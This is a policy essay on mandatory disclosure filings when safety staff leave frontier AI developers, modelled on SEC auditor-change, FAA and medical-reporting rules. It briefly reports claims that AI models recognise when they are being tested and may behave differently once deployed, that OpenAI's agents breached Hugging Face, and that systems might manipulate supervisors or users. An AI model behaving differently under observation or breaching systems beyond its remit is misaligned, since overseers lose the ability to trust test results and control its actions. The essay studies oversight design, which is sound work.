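# Designing exit-disclosure duties for safety staff leaving AI developers

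## Exit filings and the problem they address

An exit filing is a notice that a company must publish or send to a regulator when someone leaves a specified post. US public companies already file a similar notice when they change outside auditors. The same requirement could apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, when senior safety staff resign, lose their jobs or move off safety work.

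Safety staff are the people whose job is to assess, reduce or report serious risks from a developer's models. Some test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. Others look for ways to control a system that might learn to manipulate its supervisors or hide bad behaviour until it is in use. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the Superalignment team did this second job. William Saunders, who had worked at the company for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources, and that the team no longer existed (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

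Outsiders pay attention to departures like these because they can see so little else. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony. They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, but only weak obligations to share it with governments. Without effective government oversight, they argued, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". A safety researcher who leaves after seeing the test results is acting on information that the public does not have. Leaving can also be expensive, which makes it harder to dismiss as a gesture. OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (a contract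 that forbids a person to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts), according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

A departure on its own is weak evidence of a safety problem, since people also leave jobs because they want better pay, are tired, dislike a manager or want to start a company. When TIME magazine reviewed the OpenAI departures in 2024, senior researcher Jan Leike had said publicly that safety had taken a "backseat" to new products, but chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's reasons for leaving were still unknown. What the public learned depended on what each man chose to say. When the developer and the person leaving both speak, they may contradict each other, as happened after OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026. An exit filing would put a minimum set of facts on record in every case,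 even when the person leaving does not want to fight a former employer in the press.

### How the auditor-change filing works

Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, and an auditor who leaves suddenly may have seen something wrong in the accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, therefore requires a company to report its auditor's departure under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for important events between regular reports.

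The company must file within four business days after its auditor resigns, declines to stand for reappointment or is dismissed. The law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* describes this deadline as having "no exceptions". If the auditor resigns on a Tuesday, the filing is due the following Monday. Companies can often report an event in a quarterly or annual report due within the same four days, but SEC (2017) staff guidance rules this out for auditor changes.

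Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the content of company disclosures, governs what goes into the notice. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) lists the main contents:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or lost the post by dismissal, and the date;
- whether the board of directors or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision;
- whether the auditor's report for either of the past two years contained an adverse or qualified opinion, or a refusal to give one;
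- any disagreements with the auditor over those two years and the months since;
- any "reportable events" in the same period.

A "disagreement" is a dispute over accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. It counts only if it was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had the company not resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction. It must also be between senior people, those responsible for the company's financial statements and those responsible for the audit report. The company must report a disagreement even if the two sides later settled it. Reportable events are warnings from the auditor, for instance that the company lacks adequate internal controls or that the auditor can no longer rely on what management tells it. A spoken warning is enough to require disclosure, according to Thomson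 Reuters' *Down for the Account* (2015), a practice note by lawyers at Sidley Austin. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting its disputes by keeping them off paper.

Then the former auditor replies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007), an older version of Item 304 for small companies, sets out the sequence:

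1. The company gives the former auditor a copy of its disclosure no later than the day it files.
2. It asks the auditor for a letter, addressed to the SEC, saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's statements and, if not, where it disagrees.
3. If the letter is not ready, the company asks for it in time to file it within ten business days of the original notice. The auditor may send an interim letter in the meantime to flag particular concerns.
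4. The company files any letter within two business days of receiving it.

If the auditor refuses to write, the company must disclose the refusal. If the company later amends its account, it must obtain and file a new letter about the amended version. So the company cannot quietly revise its account after the auditor has agreed to it, and readers can tell a refusal from a late letter.

The older text also contains two less familiar provisions that matter for AI. First, the company must say whether it has authorised the former auditor to answer the new auditor's questions about a disagreement in full, and must explain any limit. The second provision applies when a company disagrees with its auditor over how to record a certain kind of transaction, changes auditors, and then records a similar and material transaction in a way the old auditor would apparently have rejected. The company must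 then describe the disagreement and show how the old auditor's method would have changed the accounts. This lets investors see whether the company went on to do what its former auditor had objected to.

### A notice without a reason

As Thomson Reuters points out, neither Form 8-K nor Regulation S-K requires a company to explain why it changed auditors, and companies frequently leave the reasons out. The auditor's letter does not fill this gap, because the auditor responds to what the company has written and can truthfully agree with a filing that gives no reason. Companies typically show the auditor a draft of the filing for approval, which makes open disagreement in the letter less likely.

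The Council of Institutional Investors (2008), an association of more than 130 pension funds, petitioned the SEC to have companies explain every auditor change in plain English. It cited research by the advisory firm Glass Lewis, which found that companies gave no reason for about three-fourths of the 1,322 auditor changes in 2006, up from 72% in 2005 and 59% in 2004. The Council complained that investors could not tell a company looking for better service from one trying to hide questionable accounting.

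Its main example was Computer Associates, a software company that dismissed Ernst & Young in 1999 and told investors that there had been no accounting disagreement and no reportable event. A few years later, when the SEC and the Justice Department were pursuing company officials, another version emerged, in which the company had fired the auditor in retaliation for making it disclose information about executive pay. The *New York Times* article that the Council quoted said the original filing may have complied with the rules, since the company had by then made the disclosure and no dispute remained. That is debatable, because the rule also covers settled disagreements, but it shows how much compliance can depend on the definition of "disagreement". Judging from the Thomson Reuters note, the SEC had not adopted the Council's idea by 2015, so the auditor rule offers no evidence on how well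 requiring reasons would work.

### The parts worth copying

Four parts of the auditor rule would carry over to an AI developer. One is the trigger, the event that starts the duty to file. The trigger is valuable largely because it applies whether or not the company thinks the departure is important. A company that could decide which departures mattered would have a strong reason to leave out the awkward ones. An AI rule would need to list the covered roles, whose holders' departures the company must report, and the events that count as leaving them.

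The company also gives its own account, by a deadline and under set headings. Without the headings, it could thank the researcher for years of service and say nothing else. With them, it has to state whether there was a disagreement, and someone can later check that answer.

The independent reply would become a statement by the departing person, given separately from the company's. Unlike the auditor's letter, it could raise matters that the company left out. An AI rule might then require the company to respond to the leaver's concerns, a step with no real counterpart in the auditor rule.

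When the SEC's inspector general reviewed the system, two SEC offices were responsible for receiving and reviewing companies' reports of auditor changes on time (Stachnik, *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants*, 2003). The accounting profession's own rules also required the auditor to send a letter to the SEC's chief accountant, so the regulator could learn of a change even if the company failed to report it. An exit filing for AI would gain the same protection if the departing person could write to the regulator directly rather than through the former employer.

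### Where the analogy is weak

The biggest difference is that an auditor is an outside firm, while a safety researcher is an employee. According to the SEC manual, the SEC judges an auditor's independence by considering, among other things, whether the relationship puts the auditor in the position of management or an employee of the client, or gives the two a mutual or conflicting interest. A safety researcher fails that test by being an employee. Many also hold equity in the company, so they gain when it does well and may lose money by criticising it. TIME reported that William Saunders had signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his shares, and that he thought speaking out might still cost him millions of dollars, although OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement. An audit firm that loses one client still has others, but an employee who leaves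 loses a salary and may need a recommendation from the same company to get the next job.

Auditors also need a licence, and those who audit public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards. These duties apply alongside the exit rules. Under SEC Rule 10A-1, as published by FindLaw, sending the SEC a separate report neither replaces the former auditor's letter nor reduces the auditor's professional obligations. Safety researchers have no licensing body that could bar them from practice for signing a misleading statement, and no professional association that will back them if they refuse to sign one.

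Departing auditors have more power than departing AI safety staff because a public company must replace its auditor. The SEC treats financial statements as unaudited if the firm that checked them is not registered, and the replacement will want to know what went wrong. An AI developer can lose a safety team and carry on, as OpenAI did after the Superalignment resignations. An exit filing in AI would therefore have to reveal more about what went wrong, since there might be no successor to ask.

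The auditing definition of a disagreement is hard to apply to AI safety staff. In auditing, a dispute counts if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report, and both sides are arguing about the same published accounting rules. A safety researcher usually signs no public opinion on a model, and the field has far fewer settled standards. Saunders told the Senate that his team "had to figure it out as we went along". Two competent researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to release, without either having broken a rule. A drafter would need some other test of seriousness, perhaps whether the person objected to a particular release decision or reported a concern to senior management.

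Scale and privacy are also problems. A company has one principal auditor but may employ many people who do safety work. A notice about a named employee can also expose details of their private life, which a notice about an audit firm rarely does. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the January 2026 firing to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive flatly denies. A rule that forced every company to publish its reasons would put such accusations on the public record before anyone had tested them.

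There is still a case for a filing despite these differences, but copying Item 4.01 and changing "auditor" to "researcher" would produce a poor rule. The auditor rule relies on auditors being independent and licensed, and on a replacement auditor taking over. An AI rule would need provisions in its own text to serve the same purposes.

### The decisions a drafter faces

A news search up to early December 2026 found no law or bill that would give AI developers a duty to report when safety staff leave. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the main Californian and European requirements, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, and lists no such duty. The search result is provisional, because new proposals keep arriving. In September 2026, for example, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that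 would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Anyone drafting a rule should check the full text of such bills first.

The drafter first decides what a reader should be able to learn from a departure filing, because nearly everything else depends on it. The drafter then chooses which roles and events trigger the duty. For the company's account, the drafter can compare two models already in use: Form U5, which US brokerages file when a registered employee leaves, and the notices and references that UK financial firms must provide. The drafter can then settle how to take the departing person's statement, what to do when it conflicts with the company's account, and how to protect it from nondisclosure agreements (contracts that forbid a person to reveal confidential information) and from threats to the person's equity.

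The drafter then has to choose between public and confidential filing, which affects how candid people will be. The drafter also has to keep the stated reasons from becoming boilerplate that could describe almost any case, and to limit the harm to hiring, frank discussion inside the company and the careers of the people named. Legal authority comes last because it is easier to identify which regulator could adopt the rule once its requirements are clear. The full draft can then be tested on real departures.

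## Deciding what a departure filing should reveal

The auditor-change filing is mainly for investors. A filing about AI safety staff could have several audiences with different needs. It could warn a regulator about a specific hazard, show that a company has lost capacity for safety work, deter retaliation against staff who raise concerns, or inform the public and investors. The drafter has to rank these purposes before writing the form, because a question that serves one can be useless for another.

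### Four purposes and what each requires

Suppose a tester resigns knowing that a model due for release next month gave usable instructions for making a biological weapon, and that managers have done nothing about it. To act on this, a regulator would need to know which model it was, what the test involved, where the company keeps the results and which managers have seen them. The tester's reason for leaving hardly matters, because someone can leave for a better salary and still know about a dangerous test result. The form therefore needs a direct question for every leaver, such as "Do you know of a serious risk that the company has not dealt with?"

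Lost capacity is mostly lost staff and unfinished work. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated OpenAI's researchers on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks). The article named eight who had left, besides Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Losing eight people matters far more to a team of 20 than to a team of 200, so a list of names is not enough. The company would also have to give the team's size before and after the departures, say who had taken over the work, and list any tests or projects that had stopped.

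At present, outsiders piece together the record of departures themselves. A Gizmodo writer who tried to assemble a timeline of OpenAI's safety leadership began with Leike's exit and the end of the Superalignment team in May 2024. Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on readiness for AGI, left that October. Mission Alignment, which the writer took to be Superalignment's successor, disbanded in February 2026. The writer warned that the timeline might be missing details, though OpenAI could quickly have produced an accurate one from its personnel records.

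To deter retaliation, the filing would have to show when the person raised a concern and with whom, when the company changed the person's duties or ended the job, and who made that decision. A single filing would rarely prove retaliation, since a manager can have a good reason to dismiss someone who complained last month. But with enough filings, a regulator could check whether people who raise concerns lose their posts more often than their colleagues do. Managers who expected that check would have a reason to be careful before removing someone who had raised a concern.

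Members of the public and investors need something short that they can compare across companies. Investors' interest is growing because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Both would have to describe their risks in a prospectus. But investors care about risks to the company's value, which are not always the same as risks to everyone else. A public notice also should not explain how a model can help make a weapon, although the regulator would want that detail.

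| Purpose | What the filing must contain | Who knows it | Does the reason for leaving matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a regulator of a hazard | Model, risk, evidence, earlier internal reports | Mainly the leaver | Very little |
| Show lost safety capacity | Role, team size, successor, work stopped | The company | Very little |
| Deter retaliation | Dates of concerns and of decisions about the person, and who took them | Both | Yes |
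| Inform the public or investors | Short, comparable facts, with the company's reply | Both | Yes, as context |

A drafter who skips this step will probably end up with one large box headed "reason for leaving", because that is the natural question to ask about a resignation. The answer does little to serve the first two purposes in the table.

### The Coxon and Robinson resignations

Two people who left in the autumn of 2026 explained themselves at length in public, and their accounts show how much of this information a voluntary statement provides.

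Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote on X. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as adding that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight.

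The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Coxon as a pretraining researcher, someone who works on the first and largest stage of training a model. He was not a safety researcher. According to the article, he complained that private companies should not be making decisions of this kind alone, and that the safety work at both companies could not withstand competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake.

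He was more specific in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later. That answer matters more to a regulator looking for a hazard to investigate than anything in the viral post, and the public has it only because a reporter followed up.

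Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Huamani's requests for comment, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had issued no corporate response. Two Anthropic employees did reply, but their statements don't commit the company to anything. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), agreed with Coxon and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that concern rises with seniority. Nolan notes that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

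David Robinson was much closer to the kind of person an exit filing would cover. By his own account, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He says he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks (Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). In early October he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He told Simon (2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*) that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI.

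In his essay, Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His example was the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own AI agents. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of backup, so that one human mistake could not lead to disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next.

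In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. All of that could be true and Robinson could still be right about the pace of launches. A required company response would be more useful if it had to state whether the company accepts each of the departing employee's claims.

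Neither man's public case, as reported, identified a new hazard in a particular model. But both said that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which a regulator could have pursued. Coxon called this a daily fact of the work, and Robinson warned that such models might behave differently once in use. If they are right, some published test results may be too reassuring. Had the regulator received a departure filing, it could have asked which models did this, how often, and whether Robinson's 12 safety reports had allowed for it. The essay also leaves the capacity question open, because whether the thirteenth report will be worse after Robinson's resignation depends on who writes it.

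Readers also argued about motive. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, relays one online commenter's proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. The joke was that people discover their principles once they are rich. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall, who is sceptical of both AI enthusiasts and people who predict catastrophe, found Robinson a fairly reliable witness, partly because Robinson had joined OpenAI with similar doubts. But he wondered whether anyone can work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. A line about equity on the form would help readers judge motive, but it would not settle much, because someone who has already sold can afford to criticise, while someone who still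 holds shares loses money if the criticism is effective.

### Disagreement over what departures mean

Coxon and Robinson may be unusual. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers in early 2025, one participant described talking to many people who had left leading AI companies at least partly because they thought their employer was not cautious enough. By this account, their main reasons for leaving were that they found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Most had not left in protest, and most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. This evidence is second-hand, and one person's contacts may not be typical, but it suggests that departing researchers are often both worried about their employer's caution and looking for a better job.

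Others in the discussion interpreted the same departures differently. One thought that only one or two safety researchers had ever quit a leading company to protest its safety policies. Another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. They disagreed about Brundage in particular. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes a post in which he wrote, "I think I can be more effective externally." One participant took this to mean that safety policies were not among his reasons for leaving, while another thought his harsher writing afterwards made clear that they were.

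A former OpenAI employee who joined the exchange said that distrust of the company's leadership had been a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies had not. Had policies been the reason, the former employee said, it would have made sense to first find out exactly what security measures OpenAI had and raise specific objections internally. A departure form could require people to state whether they raised specific objections before leaving, because others can check this. Motives are hard to verify, even for the person who has them. One participant also suspected that some people might prefer to cite safety because it sounds better than poor performance.

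Public resignation letters do not always give regulators something specific to investigate. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and gave a clear reason that a regulator could look into, her reservations about the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users.

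### How much a stated reason is worth

A stated safety reason is useful evidence of a serious problem only if departing staff give it more often when there is such a problem than when there is not. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 safety staff leave AI developers, and in 100 of those departures (10%) the company has a serious unresolved safety problem. Suppose also that leavers give a safety reason in 50% of the departures with a problem and 10% of the 900 without. That makes 50 stated safety reasons from the first group and 90 from the second, so the chance of a problem, given a stated safety reason, is 50/140, or about 36%. This is much higher than 10%, but most of the stated safety reasons still come from departures where the company has no such problem.

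Now suppose that people give safety reasons almost as readily when nothing is wrong, at rates of 12% and 10%. There are 12 stated reasons from the first group and 90 from the second, and the chance of a problem is 12/102, or about 12%. The regulator has learned almost nothing. The same formula covers both cases:

chance of a problem = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the chance of a problem before anyone gives a reason, a is the rate at which leavers give safety reasons when there is a problem, and b is the rate when there is none. The ratio of a to b matters most, and it is 5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The dispute over why people leave is largely about this ratio, which nobody has measured. Vague wording would push the ratio towards 1.

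A narrower question could raise the ratio. Suppose leavers are asked whether they reported a specific hazard in writing that the company has not resolved, and that 30% say yes when there is a problem but only 1% when there is none. That gives 30 true alarms and 9 false ones, so a "yes" means a 77% chance of a problem. However, 70 of the 100 problems would go unreported, compared with 50 under the broader question. A form could include both questions, with a "yes" to the narrow one treated as more urgent.

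If two people independently gave safety reasons for leaving the same company, the chance of a problem would rise from 36% to about 74% at the first set of rates. But colleagues influence each other. Rosie Campbell, who worked with Brundage at OpenAI, cited his departure and the end of their team among her reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer. Counting such linked exits as independent warnings would exaggerate the evidence, so the form should ask whether an earlier departure or a team closure influenced the decision to leave.

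### What a mandatory filing adds

Robinson and Coxon spoke without being legally required to, and a filing would have added only some detail to what they said. A filing would reveal much more when people leave quietly, as most of the worried departing staff in the 2025 discussion apparently did.

The filing would also record ordinary departures, which are needed for comparison. Suppose the press reports that 14 safety staff resigned from a company over safety concerns in one year. If 100 safety staff left that year, the other 86 left for other reasons or did not give their reasons. If only 20 left, something is probably wrong, at least with the working relationship between safety staff and management. The press seldom reports the total. A duty that covered every departure from a listed role would provide both the total and the number who left over safety concerns, for each company and each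 year.

Silence about safety would also become more informative. At the first set of invented rates, 860 of the 1,000 leavers give no safety reason, and about 6% of those (50 people) come from companies with a problem. Today a quiet exit doesn't give outsiders even that modest reassurance, because the person may have been afraid to speak or may not have been asked.

Filings alone would show how many leavers raised concerns, but not how many of those concerns were justified or how many problems the form missed. To estimate both, the regulator would have to investigate a random sample of the departures of leavers who raised no concerns, as well as the departures of those who did.

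Coxon's resignation carried weight partly because he gave up equity to make it. Ticking a box requires no such sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence. Some leavers will tick "no" just to finish the paperwork, and a company could then cite that answer as proof that all was well. The form should let people answer "I prefer not to say", and the regulator should count those answers separately.

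## Choosing which roles and events trigger a filing

Every company must report the same kinds of departure if a regulator is to compare them across companies. A drafter could define the covered roles with a register of named posts, a test of what work each person does, or a threshold of seniority or pay.

### A register of named posts

US airlines use a register of management posts under 14 CFR 119.65. *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (August 2026 text in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) requires each airline to have qualified people working full-time as Director of Safety, Director of Operations, Chief Pilot, Director of Maintenance and Chief Inspector, or in equivalent positions. The airline's manual must set out the duties and authority of each post and name the holder. The airline must tell the Federal Aviation Administration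 (FAA), the US aviation regulator, within 10 days of any change of personnel or vacancy. If it wants fewer or different posts, it must show the FAA that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety.

The FAA's *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), since expired, advised airlines to identify the vacant post in the notice and explain how they planned to fill it. Based on industry practice at the time, the FAA thought a reasonable vacancy might last 10 to 60 days. South Africa is stricter. Under *Administrative duties of an AOC holder*, in the Civil Aviation Regulations (2011), an airline must get the regulator's approval for a replacement before making a planned change. After a sudden departure, it must explain how it will keep operations safe in the meantime.

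A register avoids arguments after a departure about whether the post was important. Such an argument arose when Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. CNN (2026) described him as head of the Safeguards Research team, and Anthropic responded that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of the company's broader safeguards. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* called him a "Senior Safety Researcher", while Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) called him only "an Anthropic researcher". These descriptions could all be true, but they give very different impressions of what Anthropic had lost. A register would have required Anthropic to state in advance whether his post was listed and what authority it carried.

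Choosing which roles trigger a filing is easier in aviation, because an airline must have a Director of Safety. An AI developer can create, rename and abolish safety posts as it likes. An AI register would therefore have to list responsibilities that every developer must assign to a named person, such as testing for dangerous abilities, running safeguards, leading alignment research and approving safety reports. UK financial regulators keep a comparable list of senior management functions. But a register would still miss a tester who does crucial work without leading anything, and any safety work the drafter did not think of.

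### Duties and pay

A duties test would cover anyone who signs off a risk assessment, can delay a release, or decides which tests a model must pass, whatever their title. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation shows why titles are not enough. A company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that its Safety Advisory Group had taken over all safety governance (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which protective measures a model needed. OpenAI's published framework described the committee but did not name its members, so outsiders could not have known who held this authority. The chair also rotates every year, so the form would need a box for scheduled rotations.

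A test based only on sign-off would miss people who work on longer-term problems. It might not have covered Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The main advantage of a pay threshold is that a regulator could check it against the payroll. OpenAI advertised a base salary of $550,000 plus equity for its Head of Preparedness, who manages catastrophic risks (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A threshold near that level would cover that role, but probably also many engineers who do no safety work. It would leave out a junior tester who had seen an alarming result. Equity makes the calculation harder, because a threshold that counted only vested pay might have missed Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested.

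| Person | Register of posts | Sign-off test | Pay threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's Head of Preparedness | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment | Yes, if it lists research leads | Doubtful | Probably |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic | Yes, if it lists research leads | Unclear | Probably |
| David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports | Yes, if it lists that work | Probably | Unclear |
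| Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic | No | No | Depends on how it counts equity |
| A junior tester | No | Only if the tester signs off results | No |

The best definition would combine the register with the duties test and drop the pay threshold. It would exclude Coxon, which is reasonable for a rule about safety staff. For junior members of safety teams, the company could report only how many joined and left each year, which would give the regulator its totals without a notice for each person. A junior tester who knows of a hazard should still be able to send the regulator a statement on leaving.

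### Events besides resignation and dismissal

**Reassignment.** In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI three weeks earlier. He had run the Preparedness team since the previous July, when OpenAI moved his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. OpenAI did not publicly announce either move when it happened. Both men stayed at the company, so a rule limited to resignations and dismissals would not have required a filing for either. Under the airline deadline, the regulator would have known about Candela's move at least a week before his LinkedIn post.

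There is no sign that Candela moved because of a safety dispute. He wrote that he had become disconnected from hands-on work and was "back to building". OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* says he spent three months on the internship, and he later became head of recruiting. The vacancy he left matters more than his reasons for moving. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that preparedness still had no dedicated permanent head. According to the trade site VKTR, Dylan Scandinaro announced in early February 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic to take the post. The gap was about ten months, compared with the 10 to 60 days the FAA had in mind for airlines. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread preparedness work across several teams. That may have been sensible, but under an airline-style rule OpenAI would have had to persuade a regulator that it was.

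A rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status* already gives nuclear plants 30 days to report an operator's permanent reassignment, just as they must report a termination.

**Loss of sign-off authority.** A company can take away someone's power to make decisions without changing their title or salary. Hospitals can similarly restrict a doctor's privileges (permission to treat patients there), and they must report some of these restrictions to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Under NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, a hospital with concerns about a doctor's competence may assign a colleague, called a proctor, to supervise. The hospital must report this if, for more than 30 days, the doctor cannot operate without the proctor's presence or approval,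 but not if the proctor only reviews records afterwards. An AI rule could use the same distinction, requiring a filing if a safety lead who could block a release alone now needed someone else's agreement, but not if a colleague only reviewed past decisions.

**Closure or merger of a team.** When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, both leaders left that month, so their resignations would have triggered filings anyway. Nobody had to leave the company when it closed Mission Alignment in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred all seven employees to other teams and given the leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* says OpenAI did not specify where the staff had gone. A closure filing would list each person's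 new job and who had taken over the work.

Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of the team as focused on systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI could still have argued that this was not a safety team, since the company created it, according to Platformer, to promote the mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. A rule could avoid that argument by covering any team whose work the company has publicly described as safety.

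Team mergers should also trigger a filing, because they can change who a safety team reports to. In mid-2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI's chief research officer said the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in model decisions. Critics said it would leave safety staff with less independence and less power to delay a product. A filing could record the new reporting line without a judgment on who is right.

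**Non-renewal.** If safety staff work on fixed-term contracts, the end of a contract should count as an exit, whichever side decides not to renew. The NPDB makes an exception for temporary privileges that both sides agreed could not be renewed. An AI rule should not copy that exception, because a company could then avoid filing by hiring its testers on one-year contracts with no option to renew.

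**Several exits in a short period.** The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* (2024) that the senior half of OpenAI's safety team had quit within three months. A group of exits can matter even if nobody who left held a covered role, but a fixed number would be a poor trigger. Suppose 15% of safety staff leave in a normal year, each for unrelated reasons. A team of 20 then has about a 4% chance of losing three or more people in a quarter, while a team of 200 has about a 98% chance. The larger team would need a trigger of 13 exits to keep false alarms equally rare. The regulator could publish thresholds by team size, based on real turnover once it has the data.

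The count should also include only safety staff at a single company. CNN's report on the February 2026 departures grouped Sharma's resignation with one at OpenAI and at least seven at Elon Musk's xAI, including two co-founders. It was not clear why the co-founders had left.

### Underreporting by hospitals

Hospitals have had to report to the National Practitioner Data Bank since 1990, and the results suggest that companies will not always report role changes. A hospital must report when it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, so it normally need not report a restriction of 30 days or less. *Hospital peer review and the National Practitioner Data Bank* (Baldwin, 1999) examined the reports of 4,743 hospitals from 1991 to 1995. Only 34.2% reported anything in those five years, and the share reporting each year fell from 11.6% to 10.0%.

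The gap persisted through 2007, by which time 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported a restriction, according to Levine and Wolfe's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Before the database opened, the federal government expected 5,000 reports a year, but hospitals filed an average of 650.

Low numbers of reports do not prove that hospitals were evading the rule. The American Hospital Association told Good Morning America that it was inaccurate to link the number of reports to danger for patients. Singh, the data bank's research chief, found in *National Practitioner Data Bank* that larger hospitals were more likely to report than smaller ones, which is partly to be expected if they have more doctors.

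There is more direct evidence of avoidance in *Rural hospitals' experience with the National Practitioner Data Bank* (1997), a survey of 149 hospital administrators. Twenty percent described changes that could reduce the number of reports. Levine and Wolfe, who put the sample at 144 hospitals, give the most common:

- 13% monitored doctors more;
- 12% required further training instead of restricting privileges;
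- 7% had doctors resign or give up privileges;
- 5% imposed discipline lasting less than 31 days.

The 30-day cut-off gave hospitals a way to avoid reporting, but they used it less than the other three ways. The survey covered only rural hospitals and relied on what administrators were willing to admit. Some of the changes may have been good for patients, since a doctor with a weak skill may need training more than a suspension. A medical board member also told Levine and Wolfe that hospitals were giving doctors leaves of absence instead of suspensions.

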